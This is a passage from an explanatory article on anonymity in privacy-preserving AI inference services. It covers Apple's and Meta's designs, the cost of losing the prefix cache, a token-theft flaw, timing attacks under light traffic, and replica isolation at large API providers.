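Part of the system still depends on ordinary audits. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), for example, covers the system that prepares nodes for service. Such an audit can show that a company followed its procedures over a certain period, but a user's device can't check that before sending a prompt.

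### What anonymity costs

Encryption and identity checks add fairly little computing time. In tests with a small model, Llama 3 8B, *OpenPcc* added less than 10% to the GPU time per request. Losing the prefix cache could add much more. Apple can't use cache-aware routing, because it forbids routing by user or content and its load balancer can't read the prompt. Apple also deletes a user's data after each response, so it can't keep a private conversation in the cache.

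In a conversation of ten turns that each add 1,000 tokens, a model with a perfect cache processes each token once, or 10,000 in total. Without a cache, it reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, for a total of 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens. A provider could still cache instructions that are the same for everyone, because they reveal nothing about a particular user.

Apple seems to have found a compromise for longer tasks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new entry in Apple's security guide for an agent that converses over a persistent connection and keeps limited information between requests. This presumably saves some rereading, but it also lets whoever controls the machine see more of one conversation.

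Anonymity also makes abuse harder to stop. An ordinary API key ties each request to an account, which the provider can bill, limit or close. When Apple issues one-time access tokens, it limits each user to roughly several million tokens of text per day. But Zhou and colleagues showed that someone who copied the access tokens from a victim's Mac could use them on another Mac and use up the victim's allowance. Apple couldn't tell the thief from the owner, and the owner couldn't cancel the access tokens. Apple confirmed the flaw and released a fix in macOS 26.2.

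Apple avoids the billing problem because the service is free with its devices. A company that charges for its model could sell blind-signed tokens in advance, each worth a fixed amount of computing. But it then couldn't give customers the itemized bills that many businesses would want.

None of these systems can hide a name that the user puts in the prompt. Apple's service summarizes emails, which often contain names and addresses. Meta's service may send web searches outside the protected machines in plain text, up to five per prompt and 100 characters each. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a search for an unusual name or illness might reveal it.

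When traffic is light, an attacker may be able to identify a user's request by its timing. Suppose an attacker watches the victim's internet connection and knows to within 50 milliseconds when a request arrives at the service. At 1,000 requests per second, about 50 others arrive in the same window. At ten per second, an average of 0.5 others arrive, and the victim's request is alone 61% of the time. If a request that arrives alone reaches a compromised node, the attacker knows whose prompt it is. Google's argument about noise is therefore stronger for a busy worldwide service than for a small region at night.

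### General-purpose APIs and single-customer capacity

The large model APIs don't appear to offer this protection. Their API keys identify the customer. To help caching, OpenAI also routes requests by organization and by how the prompt begins, which is close to the opposite of target diffusion. An intruder with access to the router could pick out one customer's requests.

Anthropic has published a design for processing prompts inside protected hardware. *OpenPcc* describes the design as a high-level overview with no version that others can deploy, and doesn't credit it with user anonymity. The paper's comparison covers only public documents and contradicts itself on other points, such as whether Anthropic's design lets users verify the hardware. Protected hardware would make a compromised server less useful to an attacker, but it wouldn't prevent someone from steering a known customer's requests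 to that server.

A company that wants to avoid sharing can pay for replicas that serve no other customers, or rent whole GPU servers and run an open-weight model on them. It should check what a provider is selling, because "reserved" capacity may only guarantee a certain speed on replicas that other customers also use.

Exclusive replicas keep other customers out of the company's queues, batches and caches, which prevents the attacks those customers could attempt. But they make targeting easier for an intruder inside the provider. An intruder who controls one of a company's eight replicas sees about an eighth of its requests and knows which company sent them. The company could route requests through a gateway that removes employees' names. The intruder would then know which company sent a prompt but not which employee, unless the prompt itself identified them.
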